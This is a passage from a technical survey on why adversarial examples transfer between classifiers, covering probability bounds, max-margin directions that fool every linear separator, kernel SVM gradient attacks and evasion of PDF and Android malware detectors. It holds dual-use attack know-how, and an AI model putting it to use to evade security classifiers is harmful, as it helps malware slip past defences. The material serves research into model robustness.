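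Confident mistakes also make the bound vacuous. If either model assigns 99% probability to a wrong label on even one input, ℓ_min is at most 0.01 under the usual cross-entropy loss, and the denominator is almost certainly negative. With two classes, any mistake means ℓ_min is at most 0.69. The targeted version of the bound is worse, because its minimum covers the target label's loss on all inputs, including those that belong to that class, and a good model gives many of those a loss close to zero.

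Both bounds also depend on β, which may not exist. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which make the network piecewise linear. The gradient can jump where two pieces meet, and then no finite β holds over the whole input space.

Yang and colleagues prove another result that involves no gradients. It assumes that each model errs on at most a fraction η of ordinary inputs, and that the distribution of crafted inputs is within ρ of the distribution of ordinary inputs in total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. If the attack fools the surrogate with probability 1 − α, it fools the target with probability at least 1 − α − 2η − ρ, because the models disagree on at most 2η of ordinary inputs and therefore on at most 2η + ρ of crafted ones. With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the attack fools the target with probability at least 83%. But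 if a detector could reliably tell crafted inputs from ordinary ones, ρ would be near 1 and the guarantee would vanish. The result is therefore more useful for attacks that produce natural-looking inputs than for attacks that add faint noise.

### Do later results tighten the bounds?

The later paper *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the worst-case global β in the lower bound with the largest curvature found at data points, which makes the constant smaller. However, the Taylor argument depends on the curvature along the whole path from the original input to the crafted one, and points on that path may not resemble the data. The bound also has the same form as before, so it still can't rise above zero even when the surrogate and the target are the same model.

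Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget was already known to make a network a better surrogate, while a large budget makes it a worse one. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that small budgets quickly made surrogates smoother and only gradually reduced their alignment with the targets. With larger budgets, the gain in smoothness levelled off but alignment kept falling.

The researchers also looked for training methods that improve both smoothness and alignment. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, attacks from ordinary surrogates fooled one target network 42.3% of the time. Adversarially trained surrogates raised this to 50.3%, and a combination of two regularisation methods, chosen to improve both quantities, raised it to 70.1%. Smoothness and alignment therefore seem to be good criteria for choosing a surrogate, even though the bound that inspired the work is too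 weak to predict these rates.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) gives each model its own limits on gradient size and curvature in the upper bound. The new bound is never looser than the original. In the numerical example with R_max = 0, halving both limits for the surrogate alone lowers the bound from 10.5% to 9.4%.

Zimmer and Karame use the bound to argue that less smooth targets resist transfer better. However, higher curvature alone makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, which suggests the opposite. Their argument therefore depends on less smooth targets also being less aligned with the surrogate, by enough to outweigh the effect of curvature. Their experiments do find that less smooth targets are more resistant, but the bound alone does not explain this.

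Other recent results take different routes:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, bound the target's expected loss near the crafted input using the surrogate's loss, how flat that loss is nearby, and a worst-case discrepancy between the models. An attacker can control the first two but can't compute the third without access to the target.
- *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) considers a whole population of targets. If their average divergence is at most κ and the wanted label has an ideal margin of γ, a targeted attack succeeds on at least 1 − 2κ/γ² of them. With κ = 0.05, a margin of 0.5 guarantees 60%, but a margin of 0.3 guarantees nothing.
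- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares two ways of choosing an attack step against models that process both images and text. It proves that one has more effect on the target than the other after a single step, assuming a smooth target and a suitable relation between the two models' gradients.

These results answer somewhat different questions, so they do not tighten the bounds on the joint rate.

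### Why imperfect alignment can be enough

In experiments, attacks often transfer between models whose gradients are far from parallel, partly because the perturbation budget is large. If the budget is five times what a white-box attack on a nearly linear target would need, a gradient alignment just above 0.2 is enough for the attack to transfer.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that in n dimensions, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least a with a given gradient is 1/a², rounded down, or n if that is smaller. When n is large enough, this gives 4 directions for a cosine of 0.5, 25 for 0.2 and 100 for 0.1. So 25 surrogates could each have a gradient with a cosine of 0.2 to the target's, even if their gradients were mutually perpendicular and a small step along one didn't change the other surrogates' losses to first order.

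The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each squared cosine is at least a², there can be at most 1/a² directions. We can reach this maximum, k, by rotating the axes until the gradient lies on the diagonal of k of them. Each of those axes then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

To apply this to an attack, suppose the loss must rise by γ for the label to change. A perturbation of length ε achieves this, under the linear approximation, if its cosine with the gradient is at least

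a = γ/(ε‖∇ℓ‖₂)

The paper prints this ratio upside down, and its verbal summary also reverses how the number of directions depends on the budget. With the correct ratio, the number of directions grows with the square of the budget and the square of the gradient's size, and falls with the square of the required increase. Doubling the budget gives about four times as many directions, up to the number of dimensions.

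Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to count adversarial directions for networks trained on handwritten digits. Since they did not know the required increase γ in advance, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most perturbations causing misclassification. They then tested each successful perturbation on a second network. The ℓ₂ budget was 5 for the fully connected pair.

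| Networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages per image, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 adversarial directions on the fully connected surrogate. If 44 perpendicular directions share the gradient equally, each has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it, so even perturbations poorly aligned with the gradient fooled the surrogate. More than half of these directions also fooled the fully connected target, but only about 15% transferred between the two convolutional models.

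Mixtures of these directions transferred more reliably. Random perturbations from the space the directions span fooled the fully connected target 89% of the time and the convolutional target 63% of the time. A mixture can lie closer to the surrogate's gradient than any of the individual directions, and an equal mixture lies exactly along the gradient. This may be why the convolutional target was much more vulnerable to mixtures than to single directions.

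Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that searches for adversarial examples within a region where the surrogate is exactly linear. This method can find smaller perturbations than the gradient attack, but for 70% of the inputs, none of the perturbations that fooled the surrogate fooled the target. Its overall transfer rate was 17%, compared with 95% for the one-step gradient attack.

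## Why can one direction fool every linear classifier that separates the same data?

An attack crafted on one linear classifier works on another only if the angle between their weight vectors is less than 90 degrees. Two classifiers can label the same data perfectly even when their weight vectors are 90 degrees or more apart. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that the max-margin direction w*, the weight vector that a hard-margin support vector machine learns from that data, is always less than 90 degrees from both. An attacker who has the data can compute w* without knowing which separator the target uses.

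### The proof

Suppose some hyperplane separates a training set of points xᵢ with labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. A separator is any pair (w, b), regardless of how it was found, for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive at every training point.

The theorem states that, for every separator and every training point (x, y), moving x far enough along −y·w* makes that separator mislabel it. Points labelled +1 therefore move in the direction of −w*, and points labelled −1 move in the direction of w*.

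The proof starts from the two dual conditions for the support vector machine:

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Taking the inner product of w* with the separator's weight vector gives

w·w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

Since the separator labels every xᵢ correctly, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0, which rearranges to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > −b·yᵢ

Now multiply each of these inequalities by αᵢ and add them up. At least one multiplier is positive, because otherwise w* would be zero, so the inequality stays strict:

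w·w* > −b Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

The attacker doesn't know the separator's offset b, but it drops out because the two classes have equal total weight. The last step is to move x by c along −y·w*. Since y² = 1,

y(w·(x − c·y·w*) + b) = y(w·x + b) − c(w·w*)

The first term on the right is positive and fixed, while the second grows with c. The label flips once c exceeds y(w·x + b)/(w·w*). This step only requires the separator to label x correctly, so the same direction also works on inputs outside the training set.

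### The same result as a picture

The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. As Crisp and Burges note in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, the max-margin hyperplane cuts the shortest line segment between the two hulls in half. If p and q are the ends of that segment, with p in the positive hull, then w* points from q to p.

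A separator gives every positive training point a positive score, so it also gives p, a weighted average of them, a positive score. By the same reasoning, q has a negative score. The score is therefore higher at p than at q, which means w·w* > 0.

This argument works for any pair of points, one from each hull. For example, the difference between one positive training point and one negative one is an adversarial direction for every separator, and so is the difference between the two class averages. The advantage of w* is that it gives the best guarantee on distance.

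### How far does the input have to move?

Scale w and w* to length 1, so that c is an ℓ₂ distance. Let γ be the separator's margin and γ* the largest margin that any separator achieves. Every training point now satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ, and the sum in the proof gives

w·w* ≥ γ Σ αᵢ

Charles and colleagues use this to show that the label flips for every step

c > y(w·x + b) / (γ Σ αᵢ)

The sum of the multipliers is 1/γ*. To see this, apply the calculation to the max-margin machine itself. Only its support vectors have positive multipliers, and each lies exactly γ* from the boundary, so the inequality becomes the equality 1 = γ* Σ αᵢ. The numerator is the distance d from x to the separator's boundary. A sufficient step is therefore

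c > d·γ*/γ

For the training point nearest the separator's boundary, d equals γ, and any step longer than γ* is enough. Geometrically, the same threshold appears because if every point moves γ* towards the other class, the two hulls touch and no hyperplane can separate them any more.

The result covers only the training point nearest each boundary, so it doesn't support Charles and colleagues' further conclusion that a single step length works for every separator at every training point. Suppose the training points are (0, 1) and (1, 1), labelled +1, and (0, −1), labelled −1. Then w* = (0, 1) and γ* = 1. The score kx₁ + x₂ separates the data for any positive k, but at (1, 1) it equals k + 1, and moving down by c lowers it only by c. The required step is therefore k + 1, which grows without limit as k increases.

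### When can two separators be attacked through each other?

Two more results follow from the step-size inequality, although Charles and colleagues don't state them. The first is just the inequality with 1/γ* in place of the sum:

cosine between w and w* ≥ γ/γ*

A separator with 90% of the largest margin has a cosine of at least 0.9 with w*. An attack along w* therefore needs a step at most 11% longer than the shortest step that would fool that separator.

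The second result is about attacks crafted on a separator other than the max-margin machine. If two separators are each close to w*, they can't be far from each other. Write r₁ and r₂ for their margins divided by γ*. The angle between them is at most arccos r₁ + arccos r₂, and this is below 90 degrees whenever

r₁² + r₂² > 1

If both margins exceed 1/√2 (about 71%) of the largest possible margin, the two weight vectors have a positive cosine, and each separator's attack direction also works on the other. The cosine is at least 0.28 when both margins are at least 80% of the largest, and at least 0.62 when both are at least 90%.

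The 71% threshold can't be lowered, as an example with two training points shows. If (0, 1) is labelled +1 and (0, −1) is labelled −1, the scores x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ + x₂ both separate the points with a margin of 0.71, while the largest possible margin is 1. Their weight vectors are perpendicular, so a step along one classifier's weight vector can fool that classifier but leaves the other's score unchanged.

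### An example with three points

Charles and colleagues use a training set in which (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have the label +1 and (0, −1) has the label −1. The max-margin machine has w* = (0, 1), an offset of 0 and a margin of 1. The multipliers are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Two other separators, A with weights (2, 1.1) and B with weights (−2, 1.1), both have offset 1. A's scores at the three points are 0.1, 4.1 and −0.1, and B's are 4.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so both label every point correctly. The inner product of their weight vectors is −4 + 1.21 = −2.79, which puts the vectors 122 degrees apart. Attacking A therefore moves every input further into B's correct side.

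Both separators have an inner product of 1.1 with w*, so a step of c along the shared direction moves each score by 1.1c towards the wrong side. The table lists the ℓ₂ distance that each attack must exceed.

| Training point | A's own attack, on A | A's own attack, on B | Along w*, on A | Along w*, on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0.044 | Never works | 0.091 | 3.73 |
| (1, 1) | 1.80 | Never works | 3.73 | 0.091 |
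| (0, −1) | 0.044 | Never works | 0.091 | 0.091 |

A step slightly longer than 0.091 fools both separators at (0, −1). At each of the other two points, fooling both takes a step of 3.73. The general formula guarantees success only for steps longer than 1 at the nearest points and longer than 41 at the farthest. These thresholds are about eleven times too large here because the formula uses the lowest cosine possible for a separator with such a narrow margin, 0.044, while the actual cosine is 0.48.

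The distances in the last two columns vary a lot, but their average, with equal weight on each class, is exactly 1 for both A and B. For A, the average distance is 1.91 for the positive class and the distance is 0.09 for the negative point. The averages match because w* happens to point along the difference between the class averages. Along that direction, the equally weighted average is half the distance between the class averages for every separator. Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general upper bound for linear classifiers that make some mistakes, which adds a term proportional to the error rate.

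The theorem covers steps along w*, but not the one-step gradient attack, which keeps only the signs of the weights. For the machine trained on (1, 0.5) and (0.76, 0.82), w* points along (3, −4). The score −3x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 4.29 also separates those two points. A step of length 0.2 along −w* from (1, 0.5) reaches this separator's boundary, and any longer step flips the label. The one-step attack moves the first feature down and the second up by equal amounts, which raises the score and leaves the label unchanged.

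An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget could measure the gap between the convex hulls in that norm instead. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, report that the link between wide margins and closest points still holds when the norm changes. In this example, the attacker would change the two features in the ratio 3 to 4. If the larger change were just over 0.16, any separator would mislabel at least one of the two points.

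### Noisy data and separate training sets

So far both classifiers have had to label the same data perfectly. In practice, the attacker and the defender usually have different data, and neither model gets everything right. Charles and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case too. They assume the following:

- Each classifier has its own training set of n points, drawn independently from the same distribution, in which no input has length greater than R.
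- Neither weight vector is longer than B. (The proof leaves out the offset b, though Charles and colleagues say it can be included.)
- The two training procedures are independent of each other.
- On at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its own training points, each classifier gives the correct label with a score of magnitude 1 or more.

For a soft-margin support vector machine, ρ is the fraction of training points with positive slack. The theorem doesn't otherwise depend on how either classifier was trained.

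With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is then a set S, drawn from both training sets, whose max-margin direction works against both classifiers at every point in S. From each training set, S contains at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points. The proof is mostly a matter of finding S. A standard bound on how well linear classifiers generalise limits each one's error rate on fresh data, and the other classifier's training set is fresh data. Removing every point that either classifier gets wrong leaves a set that both of them separate, so the original theorem applies to it. Each training set can lose about ρn points to its own classifier and another ρn to the other one, which explains the factor of 2.

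The product BR measures how wide the data are compared with the margin, which is 1/B for a weight vector of length B. With ρ = 0.05, the guaranteed share of each training set is:

| Points in each training set | BR = 10 | BR = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 58% | No guarantee |
| 100,000 | 79% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 87% | 69% |

With BR = 10, the guarantee begins at about 1,160 points. If ρ is 0.5 or more, no amount of data helps. Multiplying the weight vector by a constant greater than 1 can sometimes lower ρ, since it scales every score up without changing any labels, but it also increases B by the same factor.

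This makes the theorem least informative about heavily regularised machines. When C is very low, nearly all the training points can lie inside the margin, which pushes ρ towards 1. Yet such machines should agree especially well. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained linear support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. At C = 0.00001, the weight vector was about 4 degrees from the difference between the class averages. Two large samples from the same distribution have similar class averages, so machines trained on them in this way would have nearly parallel weight vectors.

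S depends on which points the target classifies correctly, so an attacker who can't query the target can't compute S. The theorem proves that a shared direction exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the score for the correct label k minus the score for any other label l is a linear function with weight vector wₖ − wₗ. If the classifier labels all the training data correctly, this difference is positive at every training point of class k and negative at every training point of class l, so it separates the two classes.

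The two-class theorem now applies to each pair of classes k and l. A hard-margin machine trained on only those two classes has a weight vector w*ₖₗ. Moving any correctly labelled point of class k far enough against w*ₖₗ makes the score for l exceed the score for k, whichever accurate linear classifier the target uses. With ten digits, there are 45 such directions, one for each pair, and nine of them work against any given digit.

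The guarantee is only for untargeted attacks, because a third class may have the highest score by the time l overtakes k.

The version for independent training sets needs more data. Here n counts only the training points in classes k and l, and at least a fraction 1 − ρ of them must have the correct label and a gap of more than 1 between the two scores. Since the difference between two weight vectors can be twice as long as either, the middle term doubles:

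(1 − 2ρ)n − 4BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

If 10,000 training images are spread evenly over ten digits, any two digits together have n = 2,000 images. With BR = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the formula then gives a negative share, which guarantees nothing. With 60,000 images and the same BR and ρ, n is 12,000 and the guaranteed share is 42%.

### What can an attacker do with this?

Suppose an attacker knows only that the target is a linear support vector machine trained on similar data. The simplest plan is to train a surrogate of the same kind and craft adversarial examples against it. If the attacker has the target's own training data and uses the same value of C, the surrogate is a copy of the target, so every example that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

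The 71% result gives some reason to expect attacks to transfer between support vector machines trained on different data. Suppose one hyperplane separates the two classes in the pooled training sets. If each machine keeps more than 71% of the largest possible margin on the pooled data, attacks on either machine also work on the other. Each machine maximises the margin on its own training set, so this condition is plausible when both sets are large, but the attacker can't check it without the target's data. In an experiment on digit images, Charles and colleagues found that attacks on one support vector machine often fooled others trained on different images.

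An even cruder method needs no training. If the target labels 95% of each class correctly, the attacker can pick one random example from each class, and there is a 90% chance that the target labels both correctly. If it does, the difference between the two examples is an adversarial direction for the target. The difference between the class averages is less noisy because it averages over all such pairs. This averaged direction isn't guaranteed to work on a target that makes mistakes, but Tramèr and colleagues found that every linear model they tried on 3s and 7s either had a positive cosine with it or had low accuracy.

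The surrogate can be a logistic regression model instead of a support vector machine. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on unregularised logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction when the data are separable and the classifier has no offset. Convergence is very slow, so a surrogate whose training stops when the training error reaches zero may still be some distance from w*.

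Choosing the wrong C could reduce transfer more. Tanay and Griffin made an artificial data set of two image classes and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A hard-margin machine fitted all the noise, and its weight vector ended up about 87 degrees from the difference between the class averages. The weight vector of a soft-margin machine trained on the same images was only 3 degrees from that difference. The angle between the two weight vectors was therefore at least 84 degrees, so their cosine was at most 0.1. An attack that follows the hard-margin machine's weight vector would have to move an image at least ten times its distance from the soft-margin machine's boundary to reach that boundary, and might never reach it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the soft-margin machine misclassified some of the noise and so didn't separate the data.

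### Why the direction may not give an adversarial example

The theorem's main weakness is that the perturbation it requires may be large, and Charles and colleagues suggest limiting its size as a natural next step. Every training point lies at least γ* from the max-margin boundary, so no ℓ₂ perturbation shorter than γ* can fool the max-margin machine on its own training data, and γ* is large when the classes are far apart.

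Another of Tanay and Griffin's artificial data sets is an extreme case of this. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the entire right half grey to reach its boundary, an ℓ₂ distance of about 35. Going the same distance again produces an ordinary member of the other class. The theorem holds here, but the result would not normally be called an adversarial example.

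Handwritten digits are a less clear-cut case. Tanay and Griffin needed an ℓ₂ step of 4.6 to make a linear support vector machine misclassify 99% of the 3s and 7s in the test set. They argue that such perturbations are plainly visible and look like one average digit minus the other. Tramèr and colleagues moved digits by 4 along the difference between the averages, which cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%. A faint "ghost" digit appeared in some images, but the team considered the correct labels obvious. Both descriptions can be right. The perturbations can fool an automatic reader, but a person checking the images would probably notice the change and still read the digits correctly.

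Whether a change is visible also matters less outside images. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same shift to Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing an average of fewer than 10 features reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65%. The attacker would still have to build a working app with the altered features.

Even with a wide margin, a small change to the image can sometimes fool the machine, because the margin is a distance in the machine's own features and preprocessing can stretch some directions enormously. Tanay and Griffin first whitened the digit images, rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction. The machine's test error was only 1.5%, but a perturbation with a pixel distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its classification because the rescaling had magnified tiny numerical errors.

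Even on unprocessed digits, raising C from 0.00001 to 10 in their experiments moved the boundary closer to the images and turned the weight vector from 4 to 83 degrees away from the difference between the averages. A high C therefore makes a machine easier to fool along its own weight vector. It doesn't shorten the average step needed along the shared direction, the difference between the averages. For every separator, that step is still half the distance between the averages.

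If the correct labels themselves follow a linear rule, that rule is one of the separators, so the theorem applies to it too. Moving an input far enough along w* therefore changes its true label, and the classifier's new answer may be correct. Suppose that in the three-point example the true label is +1 exactly when x₂ is positive. Moving (0, −1) up by 0.1 fools both A and B without changing the true label. But (−1, 1) must move down by 3.73 to change B's answer, and its true label changes once it has moved down by 1.

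Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out what happens if the attacker must leave the true rule's score unchanged. The perturbation then has to be perpendicular to the true rule's weight vector. If the model's weight vector has cosine m with the true one, and d is the distance to the model's boundary, such an attack exists within an ℓ₂ budget ε only if

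ε√(1 − m²) ≥ d

With m = 0.95, the attacker has to move the input 3.2 times as far as without the restriction. This may matter little in high dimensions. For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 and a budget of 0.1, their formula gives such an attack for 62% of inputs in 784 dimensions and 99.8% in 10,000.

These attacks do not always transfer, though. Suppose a surrogate and a target each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true rule, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two models is then 0.95², or about 0.90, so an ordinary attack on the surrogate transfers very well. All of that transfer comes from the component along the true rule. If the attacker removes that component to keep the true score fixed, the attack still works on the surrogate but does not change the target's score.

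## What changes when the support vector machine uses a kernel?

A kernel support vector machine is a linear classifier of feature vectors φ(x), so the max-margin results still hold for those vectors. However, the attacker can only change the input x, and the best change to x may be very different from a straight move in feature space. As a result, two machines with the same kernel can have opposing input gradients even when their weight vectors point in similar directions.

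### The input gradient

Differentiating the kernel machine's score, g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, term by term gives its input gradient:

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇ₓk(xᵢ, x)

The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues lists the gradients of three common kernels.

| Kernel | k(xᵢ, x) | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ·x | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ·x + c)ᵖ | p(xᵢ·x + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| Gaussian (RBF) | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²)(x − xᵢ) |

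For the linear kernel, the gradient is a weighted sum of support vectors that equals the constant vector w. The polynomial kernel's gradient is also a weighted sum of support vectors, but its weights depend on x.

For example, a machine with the kernel (x·z)² trained on two points, (1, 1) with label +1 and (1, −1) with label −1, has both multipliers equal to 1/4, an offset of 0 and the score g(x) = x₁x₂. The shortest way from (1, 1) to the boundary is a step of length 1 to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). But the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), so a gradient attack moves diagonally towards the origin. It stops there because the gradient is zero, and the label is still +1. A small random step off the diagonal would get the attack moving again, though this is never necessary against a linear machine.

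### Why the Gaussian gradient fades

With a Gaussian kernel, each support vector contributes a vector that lies along the line between it and x. At distance t, the length of this vector is αᵢ times

2γt · exp(−γt²)

The Gaussian kernel exp(−γt²), where t is the distance between an input and a support vector, has a slope of size 2γt·exp(−γt²). The slope is steepest at t = 1/√(2γ) and then flattens quickly. With γ = 0.5, its size is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.03 at distance 3 and about 0.00000009 at distance 6. With γ = 0.01, it is 0.08 at distance 6. Far from all the support vectors, the score is close to b, so the machine gives every input there the same label.

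The attacker can rescale a short gradient unless the computer has rounded it to zero. The gradient's direction is a more serious problem because the nearest support vectors determine it, and these usually belong to the input's own class. The attack therefore moves away from them without necessarily approaching the other class.

A one-dimensional example shows this. A Gaussian machine trained on the points 0, labelled +1, and 4, labelled −1, has its boundary at 2 for every γ, by symmetry. Suppose an attack starts from the input −0.5. With γ = 0.5, the support vector at 0 contributes about 2,400 times as much to the gradient as the one at 4, so the attack moves left, away from both points, and never reaches the boundary. With γ = 0.05, the support vector at 4 contributes about three times as much as the one at 0, so the attack moves right and succeeds.

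Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same effect on handwritten digits. They gave a gradient attack 30 steps to make two-class support vector machines with Gaussian kernels classify a 1 as a 2. The attack succeeded every time at γ = 0.05, 90% of the time at γ = 0.1 and 36% of the time at γ = 0.125. At γ = 0.5 and a lower C, it succeeded 1.5% of the time. The machines' accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 98% throughout.

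They explain the drop by comparing the kernel's width with the gap between the classes. For each support vector, they checked whether the nearest support vector of the other class was within 2/√γ. At γ = 0.125, this was true for 35% of the 1s, close to the attack's success rate. The match is much worse for the 2s. At γ = 0.025, it was true for all of them, but the attack turned only 55% into 1s.

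A failed gradient attack does not show that a machine is robust. On machines trained to recognise all ten digits with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeded about 24% of the time. That attack can lower the two highest class scores without changing which is higher, so Han and Rubinstein instead followed the gradient of the ratio between them, and this attack succeeded every time. A black-box attacker can also train the surrogate with a wider kernel than the target's, but the two machines then no longer share a feature map.

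### Steering the attack towards real data

Biggio and colleagues address the same problem by adding a second term to the attacker's objective. In their setting, malicious files have positive scores and legitimate files have negative ones. The attacker looks for an x within the budget that minimises

ĝ(x) − (τ/n) Σ exp(−dist(x, xᵢ)/h)

Here ĝ is the surrogate's score. The sum over n examples labelled as legitimate is a kernel density estimate, which is large where such examples are common. The bandwidth h controls how far each example's influence reaches, and τ sets the weight of the density term. This term pulls x towards legitimate examples even where the score is nearly flat.

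The density term also fades if the bandwidth, h, is too narrow. The experiments on PDF malware used h = 10, so a legitimate file 20 keywords away still had a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14.

The density term could also help with transfer. The surrogate has learned little about regions without training data, so an input that fools it there may not fool the target. But in the experiments, the term made no significant difference when the attacker had only a surrogate, although it made evasion significantly more likely when the attacker had full access to a Gaussian machine. One possible obstacle, according to the researchers, is that an attacker who can only add keywords may be unable to imitate a legitimate file.

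However, the term made the attack less direct and less successful against linear machines, which have no flat regions. It can also steer the attack away from sparse regions where the machine would have made a mistake.

### Shared directions that match no real input

The proof that the max-margin direction w* works against every separator uses only inner products, so it also holds for feature vectors φ(x). Moving φ(x) far enough along −y·w* changes the label given by every separator in that feature space.

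To make this move, the attacker needs an actual input z with φ(z) = φ(x) − c·y·w*. Finding z is called the pre-image problem, and often no such z exists.

The machine with score x₁x₂ shows why. Its feature map, (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), turns the two training points into (1, √2, 1) and (1, −√2, 1), and w* points along the second coordinate. Moving the first point to the boundary gives (1, 0, 1). An input with this feature vector would need x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Going slightly past the boundary doesn't help, because the only other point on this line that matches a real input is (1, −√2, 1), which comes from the opposite training point or its mirror image through the origin.

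The problem is worse with a Gaussian kernel. Every feature vector has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, so a straight move generally leaves the set of possible feature vectors immediately. The feature vectors of distinct inputs are also linearly independent, so if the machine has three or more support vectors, no move along w* ends at the feature vector of a real input.

The attacker has to settle for moving x itself, and then agreement between weight vectors is no longer enough. Consider a second classifier with the same quadratic kernel:

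g₂(x) = x₁x₂ − 3x₁² + 3

The second machine also labels (1, 1) and (1, −1) correctly, with scores of 1 and −1. Its weight vector has a positive inner product with w*, as the theorem requires. At (1, 1), however, its input gradient is (−5, 1) and the first machine's is (1, 1), so the cosine between them is −0.55. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) lowers the first machine's score from 1 to 0.81 but raises the second's from 1 to 1.38.

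The input (1, −0.1) still fools both machines, because both scores there are −0.1. But an attacker who follows the first machine's gradient from (1, 1) doesn't find it.

In some applications, the attacker faces a second pre-image problem, which is to find a real object with the features the attack computes. Biggio and colleagues note that one can turn the feature vectors in their applications back into a real email or PDF, but that this is harder when the features come from, for example, counts of short character sequences. They suggest modifying the real object at each step so that its features are as close as possible to the computed ones.

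### A sufficient condition for two machines with the same kernel

The scores of two similar machines can't differ by much, even if their gradients do. This gives a simple condition for transfer that does not involve gradients.

Suppose the surrogate and the target use the same kernel and have no offset, so that f(x) = w·φ(x) and f′(x) = w′·φ(x). Let D = ‖w − w′‖ be the distance between their weight vectors in feature space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

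|f(x) − f′(x)| = |(w − w′)·φ(x)| ≤ D·√k(x, x)

because the length of φ(x) is √k(x, x). Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use this inequality for a different purpose, to show that the scores change little when a machine loses one training example.

Now let x* be a crafted input that the surrogate misclassifies, so that −y·f(x*) is positive. The target also misclassifies x* if

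−y·f(x*) > D·√k(x*, x*)

If the machines have offsets b and b′, the right-hand side increases by |b − b′|.

Unlike the earlier bounds on the probability of transfer, this condition needs no assumption about smoothness or gradient alignment, and it applies to any crafted input, however the attacker found it. If the two machines are identical, D is 0 and the condition correctly implies that every successful attack transfers.

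A minimum-distance attack meets the condition only if D is almost zero, which is another reason to prefer a maximum-confidence attack. The required score is D for every input with a Gaussian kernel, but it rises with the input's norm with a polynomial kernel, because k(x, x) = (‖x‖₂² + c)ᵖ.

Anyone who has both machines can calculate D from kernel values at their support vectors. A black-box attacker doesn't have the target, so they have to bound D in some other way.

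### How far apart can two trained machines be?

Results on the stability of kernel machines provide such a bound. They describe training as minimising

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

where n is the number of training examples, ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space and λ is the strength of regularisation. This is the soft-margin problem without an offset, with λ = 1/(2Cn). Let κ be the largest value of √k(x, x), which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel.

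Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that deleting one training example moves the weight vector by at most κ/(2λn). Replacing an example amounts to deleting one and adding another, so it moves the weight vector by at most κ/(λn). *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) gives the same limit. If the surrogate's training set differs from the target's in q examples, then

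D ≤ qκ/(λn)

With a Gaussian kernel, n = 10,000, λ = 0.1 and q = 100, D is at most 0.1. These values would describe an attacker who has obtained 99% of the target's training data. If all the examples differ, the upper bound is κ/λ, which is 10 here, and more data doesn't reduce it.

For two independent training sets, a better approach is to compare each machine with the one that the same method would learn from the whole distribution. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, quote a bound that makes this possible. Write f_n for the machine trained on n examples and f_P for the one trained on the whole distribution. Then

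‖f_n − f_P‖ ≤ (1/λ) · ‖sample average of h(x, y)φ(x) − its expected value‖

The function h depends on f_P but not on the sample. For the hinge loss, h is a slope of the loss, so its absolute value never exceeds 1.

Neither of these papers discusses adversarial examples. The following derivation combines this bound with the same-kernel condition:

1. Each vector h(x, y)φ(x) has length at most κ, so the average of n independent ones has a root-mean-square distance of at most κ/√n from its expected value.
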